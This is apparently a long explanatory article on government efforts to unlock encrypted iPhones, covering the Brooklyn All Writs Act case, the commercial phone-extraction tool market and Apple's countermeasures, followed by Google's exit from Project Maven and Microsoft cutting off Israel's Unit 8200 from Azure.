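### The Brooklyn case

In June 2014, federal drug agents searched the home of Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine dealer in Queens, New York, and seized his iPhone 5s. They waited more than a year before seeking a warrant to search it, and then neither they nor the FBI could get past the passcode.

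The phone ran iOS 7, an older system from which Apple could extract data without the passcode or writing new software. Apple had done this for the government at least 70 times. It told the agents it would do so again if a court ordered it, and supplied technical wording for the order. On 8 October 2015, prosecutors applied for that order under the All Writs Act.

James Orenstein, the magistrate judge, declined to sign the order without hearing from Apple. He also asked Apple to address whether the Act gave him the power to issue such an order, a question Apple had avoided in its first reply. Apple then opposed the order. Feng pleaded guilty on 29 October, but the government still wanted access to the phone, saying it might help identify his customers and suppliers. By February 2016, Apple and the government were disputing about a dozen such cases around the country, including San Bernardino.

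On 29 February, Orenstein (2016), in *Memorandum and Order*, refused the government's request, mainly because he rejected its reading of the Act. The Act allows only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", which the government took to cover anything that Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein replied that this reading would make the words "usages" and "principles" redundant. He argued that it would also let a court issue such orders even if every member of Congress had voted against authorising them, because rejecting a bill is not the same as passing a ban. He called this absurd, and thought it would give judges a power to make law that the Constitution reserves for Congress.

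He found that Congress had considered the matter repeatedly since passing CALEA, the 1994 wiretapping law, and had never required companies like Apple to give this kind of help. He also noted that on the day prosecutors filed the application, Comey told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation.

This is a strong argument against the government's broadest claim, but the history of failed bills is less clear than Orenstein made it seem. In 2015, members of Congress also introduced three bills to forbid such compulsion, and Congress had not passed those either. Orenstein accepted that inaction alone can support several conclusions, but he thought hearings and proposals gave a judge more evidence. He called it "a close call" whether CALEA and related laws already amounted to a ban.

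Orenstein then held that Apple would win even if the Act did apply, because all three of the 1977 factors favoured it. He rejected the argument that Apple remained close to the crime because it licensed its software rather than selling it. Feng's licence barred him from selling the software, but Orenstein pointed out that Feng had sold methamphetamine, not software.

When considering the burden on Apple, Orenstein asked whether a court could force a drug company that morally objected to executions to supply drugs for lethal injections. The government said that would depend on the law and the facts. Orenstein found this answer unsatisfactory because it set no limit on what a court could make an unwilling company do. He also refused to treat the cost of the work as the only burden. The government had assured him that it was not asking Apple to develop a new technical ability, but he pointed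 out that it was now asking for exactly that in California.

Orenstein's reasoning on necessity anticipated the events of March. In July 2015, prosecutors in another case in the same district had written that the Department of Homeland Security had technology that could override an iPhone's passcode. They wanted to persuade a judge that agents would have got the data even without the suspect's code. The technology was a device called IP-Box, which tries one passcode after another. Three months later, prosecutors told Orenstein that the government could not get into Feng's phone without Apple.

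When Orenstein asked about the contradiction, the government answered that success depended on the phone's model and software, and that using the device on Feng's phone might trigger the erase function. Orenstein replied that the government had apparently been willing to run that risk in the other case. He ruled that the government had to prove it needed Apple, and that it had made too many conflicting statements for him to rely on any of them.

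Evidence of an outside supplier's tool, IP-Box, was enough to undermine the government's claim in this case, even though nobody had shown that it would open Feng's phone. The government had also argued that it did not have to ask its intelligence agencies for help. Orenstein did not decide that question, but he said that prosecutors who told a court "the government" could not open a phone had to prove it. Necessity was only a secondary ground for his decision. On his reading of the Act, Apple would have won even if it had been the only company able to open the phone.

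### The appeal and the passcode

The government took the case to Margo Brodie, a district judge in the same court, on 7 March. Two weeks later, the news from San Bernardino gave Apple a new argument. In a letter of 24 March, Apple's lawyer Zwillinger (2016) asked Brodie to wait for the FBI's test results. If the new method also worked on Feng's phone, he wrote, the government did not need Apple. If the government claimed it did not work, Apple would ask to test that claim and any claim that other tools would fail.

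Brodie extended the deadlines and told the government to say whether it wanted to change its application. On 8 April, eleven days after dropping the California case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) replied that it did not. Comey had said two days earlier that the FBI's new tool did not work on the iPhone 5s, Feng's model. The government was willing to continue a case it had lost once, over the phone of a man who had already pleaded guilty. That is hard to explain if it had dropped the California case to avoid an unfavourable ruling.

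The case ended two weeks later. On the evening of 21 April, someone gave investigators the passcode, and they typed it in by hand. The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told Brodie the next day, referring to the source only as "an individual". Techdirt's *DOJ Drops Other Big Case Over iPhone Encryption* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the source was Feng himself, who was awaiting sentence and had only just learned of the dispute over his phone. He had earlier claimed to have forgotten the passcode.

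Prosecutors said they no longer needed Apple's help, Fortune (2016) reported. In a statement carried by Lincoln Daily News, department spokeswoman Emily Pierce said the two cases had "never been about setting a court precedent". On 25 April, Brodie denied the government's application as moot, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*.

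| | San Bernardino | Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 5c, iOS 9 | iPhone 5s, iOS 7 |
| What the government wanted from Apple | New software | A method Apple already had |
| Magistrate judge's first decision | Order granted before hearing Apple | Order refused after hearing Apple |
| How the government got in | An outside supplier's exploit | The passcode |
| How the case ended | Order cancelled, motions moot | Application moot, refusal never reviewed |

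The two cases left Apple with a slight legal advantage. Pym's order, which gave no detailed reasons, no longer had any effect. No higher court had overruled Orenstein's 50-page opinion, so Apple's lawyers could still cite it in later cases, but it did not bind any other judge.

### What the courts never decided

No court ruled on whether the All Writs Act can force a company to write software that defeats its own security. Orenstein's case did not involve new software, and Pym never decided the question. Apple's claim that such an order would violate the First Amendment also went unanswered. No appeals court appears to have settled either question since.

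The most similar later dispute was about wiretaps. In 2018, prosecutors in Fresno, California, tried to make Facebook help them listen to encrypted voice calls on Messenger. Reuters reported that a judge refused to hold Facebook in contempt, but the courts kept the ruling sealed, so other companies can learn little from it.

The necessity test is also unclear. Pym did not have to say how hard the government must look for an alternative, or whether a tool counts as an alternative if it is very expensive or might destroy the data. A future judge could decide that a $900,000 exploit for a single model is no reasonable substitute for Apple's help. The statute allows writs that are "necessary or appropriate", which could support that decision.

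### What the FBI kept secret

When the California case ended, Apple also lost its best chance of learning how the FBI had got into the phone. Boutrous had expected that if the government still wanted Apple's help after testing the method, Pluhar would submit a new sworn statement and Apple could challenge the evidence at a hearing. Once the government withdrew, it no longer had to explain anything to Apple.

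In September 2016, the Associated Press, Vice Media and Gannett, the publisher of USA Today, sued the FBI for the supplier's name and the price. They sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records with exceptions for matters such as national security. On 30 September 2017, Tanya Chutkan, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the FBI could withhold both the name and the price. She accepted the FBI's argument that the supplier was less able than the FBI to protect its networks, so naming it might invite attacks from people who wanted the tool. She also accepted that the price could help adversaries work out how widely the FBI could use the tool.

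If the Post is right that the tool became useless within months, its theft would have posed little danger by the time Chutkan ruled. But a company that makes exploits for governments would have had others worth stealing.

The FBI also avoided a decision about whether to tell Apple of the flaw. The US government makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of repairing a flaw against its value for spying and police work. On 27 April 2016, Hess announced that the FBI would not submit the San Bernardino method. She said the FBI had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it did not know enough about any flaw for a meaningful review.

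This was probably true, since government sources told Reuters much the same. But the FBI didn't know the details because of the deal it had made. An agency can avoid the review every time by buying the use of an exploit without an explanation of how it works. Suppliers have good reason to prefer such deals, because they can no longer sell an exploit once the maker has fixed the flaw. The rules the White House published in November 2017 still allowed agreements with private companies to limit what the government disclosed.

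Apple therefore had to find the flaw without the FBI's help, and in the spring of 2016 it did not know that the flaw was in the code for accessories. According to the Post, Mozilla found and fixed the flaw in its own code within a month or two of the unlock, and Apple then included the fix in an update. Apple was lucky that the flaw was in open-source code that people outside the company were also checking, because a flaw in its private code could have lasted much longer.

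## Later iPhones that outside firms could and could not open

Azimuth's exploit, Condor, opened only the iPhone 5c, so the FBI needed a new way into any other model. It found one often enough to show that the 2016 unlock was more than luck, and by 2020 police departments across the United States were buying phone-opening tools at list prices. But success depended on the iPhone model and what Apple had changed since the last exploit. In January 2026, FBI examiners tried to open a newspaper reporter's iPhone and failed.

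### The Pensacola phones

On 6 December 2019, Mohammed Saeed Alshamrani, a Saudi air force officer, killed three American sailors and wounded eight other people at Naval Air Station Pensacola in Florida. He died in the attack. During the gunfight, he stopped to put one of his two iPhones on the floor and shoot it. Within a day, the FBI had court permission to search both phones. Its laboratory repaired them well enough to run, but the FBI did not have the passcodes.

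The FBI asked Apple for help in early January 2020. Attorney General William Barr made the request public in a speech on 13 January and said Apple had given no "substantive assistance" (Justice Department, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces the Findings of the Criminal Investigation*). Apple replied that it had handed over iCloud backups, account information and transaction records, and had supported three FBI offices for months, according to TidBITS's *FBI Cracks Pensacola Shooter's iPhone, Still Mad at Apple* (2020). Both descriptions were fair, because Apple gave the government what was on its servers but refused to defeat the lock, as it had in 2016.

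The phones were an iPhone 5 and an iPhone 7, both old by then, and many people assumed an outside supplier could open them. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a House committee in February that the bureau still could not get into them. 9to5Mac's *Despite known methods, FBI claims it still can't unlock iPhones* reported his statement with some scepticism.

On 18 May, Barr and Wray announced that the FBI had opened both phones without Apple's help. Wray said the FBI had asked every partner and every company that might have had a solution, and none had one. "So we did it ourselves," he said, according to Rev's *William Barr & Chris Wray Pensacola Shooting Press Conference Transcript* (2020). The FBI had failed to make such a search of outside companies before it took Apple to court in 2016.

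His claim that no company could help seems inconsistent with Cellebrite's advertising. By September 2020, the company was offering to extract data from every iPhone from the 4S to the 11, including both of Alshamrani's models. Cellebrite may have developed its method over the summer, or the method may not have worked on phones as damaged as his.

TidBITS reported that the FBI used an automated passcode guesser. If so, a long passcode could explain much of the delay in opening Alshamrani's phones, though this is only a guess. *Mass Extraction* (Koepke, Weil and colleagues, 2020), a study of how American police search phones, cites a 2018 estimate by the cryptographer Matthew Green that trying every eight-digit code on an iPhone would take 92 days. Wray said only that the technique was "of pretty limited application".

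Unlike Farook's phone, these held important evidence. They showed that Alshamrani had been in contact with members of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula for years and had discussed plans and tactics with them as late as the night before the attack. He had filmed the building in advance and saved his will on one of the phones. Barr said the information had already helped with an operation in Yemen against one of Alshamrani's associates, Abdullah al-Maliki.

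Barr nevertheless treated the unlock as proof that the government needed a new law. In the Justice Department's *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Updates to the Findings*, he complained that the unlock had taken over four months, "large sums of taxpayer dollars" and luck. He called hacking "not a scalable solution" and expected the odds of success to fall every year. Wray added that agents had conducted more than 500 interviews without knowing what to ask, while anyone who had helped Alshamrani had months to destroy evidence and disappear.

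Wray's complaint about delay was the stronger of the two. Investigators already had reason to suspect the connection because the terrorist group had claimed the attack and released the will in February, but they could have learned from the phones in December whom to question. Neither man gave a figure for the cost.

The unlock also avoided another court fight with Apple, at least for the moment, as Strohm (2020) noted in *FBI*. The legal question Judge Pym had left open was still unresolved.

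### The trade in phone-opening tools

Police were opening thousands of phones with commercial tools while officials argued with Apple about a few famous ones. Two of the main suppliers were Cellebrite, which many people had wrongly credited with the San Bernardino unlock, and Grayshift, an American company whose GrayKey device specialised in iPhones. Their tools connect to a phone by cable. If they have an exploit for that model and software version, they can guess passcodes without the usual waits, or copy some of the data without the passcode.

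Koepke and colleagues obtained prices from public records. These are from 2020 or earlier:

| Product | Price | How police used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite UFED | About $10,000, plus $3,000 to $4,000 a year | In their own laboratory, for many kinds of phone |
| GrayKey | $15,000 to $30,000 | In their own laboratory, for iPhones |
| Cellebrite Advanced Services | $1,950 a phone, less in bulk | By sending the phone to Cellebrite |
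| Cellebrite Premium | $75,000 to $150,000 | In their own laboratory, for harder phones |

At Cellebrite's price of $1,950 per phone, the $900,000 that the FBI probably paid in 2016 would have covered about 460 phones. Suppliers could charge so little because they sold the same exploits to many customers. In August 2018, the Seattle police sent Cellebrite an iPhone X, then Apple's most advanced model, with an unknown six-digit passcode. Cellebrite received it on 24 August, started work four days later and sent it back on 12 September.

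The study, for the civil society group Upturn, found that at least 2,000 of the more than 18,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought phone extraction tools by October 2020, including all 50 of the largest local police departments. Only 44 agencies supplied records of use, but they had carried out at least 50,000 extractions between 2015 and 2019. Smaller departments could also borrow tools from larger ones or take phones to FBI laboratories.

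Barr's claim that hacking could not scale was therefore wrong, or at least several years out of date, because hacking had already scaled for most phones. But departments that owned an extraction tool could not open every phone. Many extractions were from phones that the owner had agreed to unlock or had never locked. In 2017, 28 percent of smartphone users had no screen lock. One investigator reported opening 25 of 33 phones with the two standard products, which left about a quarter for more expensive services. The Manhattan district attorney's office could afford those services but complained that poorer offices could not. Koepke and colleagues reject that complaint, but their evidence only partly refutes it, since a department with a basic Cellebrite kit might still have no way into a new iPhone.

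The suppliers also benefited from checkm8, an exploit that an independent researcher published in September 2019. It uses a flaw in the code that older iPhones run first when they start up. Apple builds that code permanently into the chip, so no update can fix the flaw. The iPhone XS, released in 2018, and later models do not have it, and according to Koepke and colleagues, the tools could guess passcodes on these phones only much more slowly.

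Later evidence comes mostly from leaks. Cellebrite documents from April 2024 listed locked iPhones running iOS 17.4, then the newest version, as still under research. Grayshift documents from later that year listed only partial data access for most newer models running iOS 18. Neither company was permanently shut out, because a tool that fails on a new version of iOS may work a few months later. Cellebrite had announced support for iOS 13 less than three weeks after Apple released it. But a police force with a new, fully updated iPhone could no longer assume that a company already sold a tool to unlock it.

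### Apple's countermeasures

Apple repeatedly changed the iPhone to make it harder for outside firms to open. In July 2018, it began shutting off data through the charging port an hour after the owner last unlocked the phone, though the phone would still charge. This would have blocked an attack through the accessory software, such as Condor, on any seized phone that had been locked for more than an hour.

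Within days, ElcomSoft, a forensic software company, found a way around the one-hour limit. Plugging in an ordinary accessory before the hour was up restarted the timer, so an officer could keep the port open with a cheap adapter. Apple tightened the rule. In February 2025, it fixed another flaw that let someone holding a locked phone turn the protection off, and said attackers might already have used that flaw against specific people.

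The next change dealt with phones that police had seized while they were switched on. When an iPhone starts, most of its files stay encrypted until the owner enters the passcode. After that first unlock, the phone keeps many of the decryption keys in memory, even when the screen is locked, so that apps can work in the background. A tool that gets into the phone in this state can copy far more data without the passcode than it could before the first unlock. Forensic laboratories therefore kept seized phones charged and running, sometimes for weeks, while they waited for an exploit.

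In 2024, Apple made iPhones restart automatically after three days without an unlock, which clears those keys. Police examiners noticed the restarts before Apple had explained the feature, and some speculated that newly arrived iPhones were signalling others to restart. The deadline matters most to departments that have to send phones to an outside firm. The Seattle police's iPhone X waited four days at Cellebrite before anyone worked on it, and a phone with the new software would have restarted by then. Examiners could still have tried to guess its passcode, but that is harder than getting in before a restart.

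Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022, is a setting for people such as journalists and dissidents who expect a skilled attacker. It turns off features that attackers have used to get in, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation says include certain web technologies and link previews in messages. More important for a seized phone, the owner has to unlock it before it will connect to an accessory or a computer, so an examiner cannot connect one even in the first hour after the phone locks. Apple leaves the mode off by default because it makes the phone less convenient, and few people use it.

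Apple's most ambitious change came with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Many exploits work by making a program read or write memory it should not touch. The new phones give each small block of memory one of 16 tags, and give the same tag to the pointer the program uses to reach it. If the tags do not match, the phone stops the program. An attacker who runs past the end of one block into the next, or uses a block after the program has released it, will usually crash the program instead of taking it over.

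Memory tagging makes a family of flaws harder to exploit, including ones Apple has not found, while most repairs fix a single flaw. Suppliers then have to find rarer flaws or combine more of them, which takes more time and money. Memory tagging does not protect older iPhones or stop attacks that do not tamper with the running software. Skorobogatov's chip-copying method was such an attack, though later iPhones have other defences against it.

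### A reporter's iPhone in Lockdown Mode

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covers the federal government. They were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor whom prosecutors accused of leaking classified material to her. They took her iPhone, two laptops, a hard drive, a voice recorder and a running watch.

In a filing of 30 January, the government told the court that the FBI's forensic examiners, the Computer Analysis Response Team (CART), "could not extract" a Washington Post reporter's iPhone because it was in Lockdown Mode. 404 Media's *FBI Couldn't Get into WaPo Reporter's iPhone* first reported the passage, and Schneier on Security's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (2026) quotes it. The filing is better evidence that Lockdown Mode works than Apple's own claims, because the government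 had no obvious reason to exaggerate Apple's success.

The agents had more success with Natanson's work laptop. *FBI stymied by Apple's Lockdown Mode after seizing journalist's iPhone* (Brodkin, 2026) reports that they told her to put her finger on its fingerprint reader, and it opened. They could not get into her personal laptop, according to a court filing by The Washington Post (2026) that cites the FBI's sworn declaration.

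The failure shows less than it might seem to, because the examiners probably had the phone for only a week, and the FBI needed more than four months to open Alshamrani's. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026) reports that on 21 January the magistrate judge, William Porter, ordered the government to preserve the material and not review it. The examiners seem to have stopped work then, since Porter later had to change the order to let them finish. 9to5Mac's longer estimate, about two weeks, was based on the date of the filing.

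CART is also only one team, and another part of the FBI may know of a better method, as one did in 2016. The 2026 filing shows that the FBI's ordinary forensic tools did not work on this phone in January, but the Remote Operations Unit, an intelligence agency or an outside supplier might have been able to open it.

Porter (2026), in *Order*, let the examiners resume on 9 April, provided that they had no connection with the investigation and did not read what they extracted. They were still struggling with the running watch on 26 May, when Porter (2026) issued a further *Order*. He did not mention the iPhone in either order, so the orders do not show whether the FBI eventually got into it.

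Even if the government had opened the phone, prosecutors could not have searched it freely, so the law may protect a reporter more than the phone does. Porter had ruled in February that the court would search the devices itself, because letting the government do so would leave its "fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". A district judge upheld the ruling on 4 May, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026). In November, a federal appeals court blocked the Justice Department from searching journalists' records in national security leak investigations, as Tameez (2026) reported in *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists' records*.

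### Hacking instead of compelled help

Two years before the San Bernardino case, the computer security researchers Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued in *Lawful Hacking* (2014) that the police should break into devices rather than make companies weaken them.

The four researchers were writing about wiretaps, at a time when the FBI wanted Congress to extend CALEA to make internet services build in access for the police too. They objected that any such access is a weakness in a product that everyone uses, and that somebody else will eventually find it. This had happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders used the interception software in Vodafone's exchanges to listen to the prime minister's calls.

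Their alternative relies on the flaws that complicated software always has. With a warrant, the police can use an existing flaw to get into a suspect's device without making anyone else's less safe. Because this takes some effort for each target, it also discourages mass surveillance.

The obvious objection is that this gives the police an interest in keeping everyone's devices insecure. If they buy an exploit and don't report the flaw, criminals and foreign spies can find and use it too. This is a real possibility, since Mozilla independently found the flaw behind Condor. Bellovin and his co-authors had anticipated the problem and proposed that the police should normally report a flaw to the maker as soon as they find or buy it, then keep using it until the repair reaches their target. They thought this would work because repairs took long enough and new flaws turned up often enough.

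Disclosing flaws to the manufacturer while still using them should work even better for seized phones, since a phone in an evidence room does not install updates. But the FBI's 2016 deal left the bureau with nothing to report, and suppliers with many customers, such as Cellebrite, have even more reason to keep their exploits secret. The United States ended up with lawful hacking largely without the disclosure that its best-known advocates had said should come with it.

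Barr objected that outside help was costly and unreliable. He was right about the cost of opening the hardest phones, but not the rest. Compelled help would also have cost money, since Pym's order would have taken weeks of Apple's engineers' time. Reliability is the harder problem. Nobody can say before an examiner tries whether a particular phone will take an afternoon or five months, and investigators of a terrorist attack need the answer in the first week. A law requiring Apple to maintain a way to unlock its phones would be more dependable, at least until suspects moved to products from companies beyond the law's reach.

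Koepke and colleagues make the opposite objection, that hacking phones has become too easy. Police used these tools in cases of shoplifting and graffiti, and 40 of the 81 departments that answered the researchers' requests had no policy on how to use them. Police have to choose their targets when an exploit is expensive, but they have an incentive to use a $15,000 box on every phone that comes in.

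On balance, letting the police hack phones still seems better than forcing companies to help, provided that the police report flaws. A delay in one investigation is serious, but a built-in weakness would expose every iPhone owner, and the police get into most of the phones they seize. The argument for hacking is weakest when the police need to open a new phone in an emergency, and Apple's recent changes have made that situation more common.

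In 2016, the FBI got around Apple's refusal to help unlock the San Bernardino iPhone by using a small firm's exploit. Ten years later, the FBI's examiners could not open Natanson's phone in the time they had. Apple regained some of its power to refuse because it still made the iPhone. It could study the attacks, change the software on phones it had already sold, and redesign the chips in later ones. It could do little for old phones with permanent flaws, and it could not know which exploits its opponents were holding back.

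## Google, Microsoft and the military customers who moved to other suppliers

In 2018, Google decided to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and in 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the Israeli military's cloud services. Both customers needed software and computing power every day, which no exploit could provide, so they moved to other suppliers.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with software to label drone footage. Google signed a contract that September to supply AI tools for this work. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that the deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government. According to a leaked sales email, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months and the programme's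 budget was expected to reach $250 million a year. Fortune (2018) also reported that an unnamed defence official called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to more Pentagon work for Google.

Most of Google's staff learned of the contract from the press in March 2018. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition to cancel it and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Executives replied that the tools did non-offensive work and would save lives. On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would finish the contract but not renew it when it expired in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company did not rule out other military AI contracts. On 7 June, Google published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

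The Pentagon therefore had nine months' notice. Palantir, a data analysis company whose software American forces had used in Afghanistan since 2011, stepped in "shortly after" Google withdrew, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* relays a report that Microsoft and Amazon also took on some of the work. The date of the handover is not public, but The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* appeared on 11 December 2019, so the Pentagon waited at most about nine months after Google's contract ended, and perhaps not at all.

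Google may not have left Maven completely either. The Intercept (2019) reported that in an email to staff that year, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, repeated the pledge to leave but hedged on whether the company would cut every tie with the project.

There is no public figure for what the switch cost the Pentagon. It later paid Palantir far more than it had paid Google, but for a much larger system. Palantir's contract was worth up to $480 million in 2024, and its ceiling was about $1.3 billion a year later. Maven had begun by labelling drone images. By 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, was demonstrating how commanders could use Palantir's version, which included Anthropic's Claude, to target weapons. He said in remarks carried by LexisNexis that the same steps had "literally" taken hours when the project started. Palantir says that its software makes no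 lethal decisions and that people choose and approve the targets.

Google's refusal stopped its engineers from working on Maven, as the petition had asked. It did not keep AI out of targeting, and there is no sign that it slowed the programme much.

The Pentagon came to depend on Palantir, Google's replacement on Maven. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) describes a notice the Pentagon published in 2023 to justify buying Palantir's Maven software without competition. Google had left when Maven was a small experiment that other companies could take over. If Palantir had refused in 2023, when the system was already in use, the Pentagon would have had a much harder time.

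### Why Google changed its policy

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. In 2026, Google signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI in classified work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compared that deal with the events of 2018 and judged that Google's staff now had little power to stop it.

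Google may have reversed its position partly because it had watched rivals take the business it turned down. It had wanted Maven as a way into a larger market. In October 2018 it also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Palantir then built a very large business on Maven, which Google had left.

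But the pledge had kept Google out of only certain kinds of defence work, and the company returned to military customers long before dropping it. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. An Israeli procurement document obtained by The Intercept (2024) required two state-owned weapons manufacturers to use the two companies' clouds. In December 2022, Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion among four companies.

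The lost business may have led Google to reverse its policy, but neither the timing nor any public evidence shows that it did. Almost six years passed between the end of the Maven contract and the reversal, and in that time chatbots transformed the AI industry and a new administration took office in Washington. Google could drop the pledge without anyone else's agreement because it was only company policy.

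### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

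The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's calls. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both organisations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Several Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Three said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft denied that its leaders had known of or supported any such surveillance, and said Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes.

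In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200 (Manila Bulletin, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). In May, Microsoft announced that a review of its Israeli military contracts had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August article, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review (Microsoft, 2025).

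On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services used by "a unit" of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that the investigators had never opened the customer's files, out of respect for its privacy, and had relied on Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not look up because it had bound itself not to inspect how the customer was using the service.

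This is why so much of the story still depends on leaks:

| | Confirmed by Microsoft | From leaked documents or unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Customer it cut off | A unit of the defence ministry | Unit 8200 |
| Use of Azure | Storage in the Netherlands, and AI services | Recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls |
| Amount of data | No figure | 11,500 terabytes for the whole Israeli military in the Netherlands, of which this project may have had up to 8,000 |
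| Where the data went | To another provider, after the customer moved it in August 2025 | Amazon Web Services |

The Israeli military's account is the least reliable. After the August article, the military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it "on the storage or processing of data", but Microsoft's findings seven weeks later contradicted this.

### Where the recordings went

The recordings had probably left Microsoft's servers well before Microsoft acted. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Microsoft's part in the transfer. The group submitted screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers and said they showed a bulk transfer from Europe to Israel beginning on 7 August, the day after the article. It also alleged that Microsoft had enabled this by raising the limits on how much data the customer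 could move at once. Microsoft replied that the customer owned the data and that moving it in August "was their choice", according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). Microsoft denied that the transfer had impeded its investigation.

The complaint implies that the transfer had finished by 15 August, when Microsoft announced its second review. If so, and if the 8,000-terabyte figure is right, the unit moved about 1,000 terabytes a day. A transfer that fast would plausibly have needed the higher limits. Either way, the unit had at least seven weeks to save its data between the article and the cut-off.

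Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to put the recordings on Amazon's cloud. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* notes that neither Amazon nor the military responded to questions about this. Amazon would have been a natural choice, because the Nimbus contract was written to guard against a refusal like Microsoft's. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes leaked Israeli finance ministry documents showing that Nimbus forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaks their own terms. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy penalties. Officials had worried that a supplier might decide a customer was "causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept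 such conditions. Google disputes this account and says its terms of service still apply, but it would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

Unit 8200 also lost Microsoft's tools for searching and analysing the recordings. Replacing these tools was harder than saving the recordings, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted that the move to a new provider would take time. Unnamed military officials told Israeli reporters that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off did "no damage" to the military's capabilities. But an opinion article, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, claimed that the cut-off had already affected signals intelligence.

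Both accounts may be biased, since the officials would not have wanted to reveal a weakness and the article was arguing that Israel depended too much on foreign companies. The move most likely interrupted analysis for an unknown length of time and caused little or no loss of data. Nobody has published what the move cost. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that using Azure had cost significantly more than buying servers would have, so the unit may have had a cheaper option, at least for storage.

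### What Microsoft's refusal changed

Microsoft cut off one unit's use of particular services and kept the rest of the defence ministry as a customer. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), says the company still sells the ministry software, Azure and AI services, including translation. The report leaves the September findings unchanged and adds little about the surveillance. Its only information about what happened to the data comes from press reports that the ministry planned to move it to a competitor.

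The consequences inside the company were larger. A team from headquarters went to Israel in the spring of 2026 to examine the local branch's dealings with the defence ministry, and in May the branch's head, Alon Haimovich, left along with several other managers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that headquarters thought the branch had not been open about how the ministry used Azure. Microsoft has also promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, has created an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse, and is re-examining how it handles staff with foreign security clearances. These changes are sensible if the branch did withhold information from headquarters, but none of them would let Microsoft see what a customer stores.

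In 2023, Microsoft had estimated that its work with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Soon after the cut-off, the Israeli military still relied largely on Microsoft's servers, according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*. But by May 2026, Globes was citing estimates that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Microsoft's refusal explains only part of this lost business, because the government had been urging its agencies to move to the Nimbus companies since 2021 and some units would have moved anyway.

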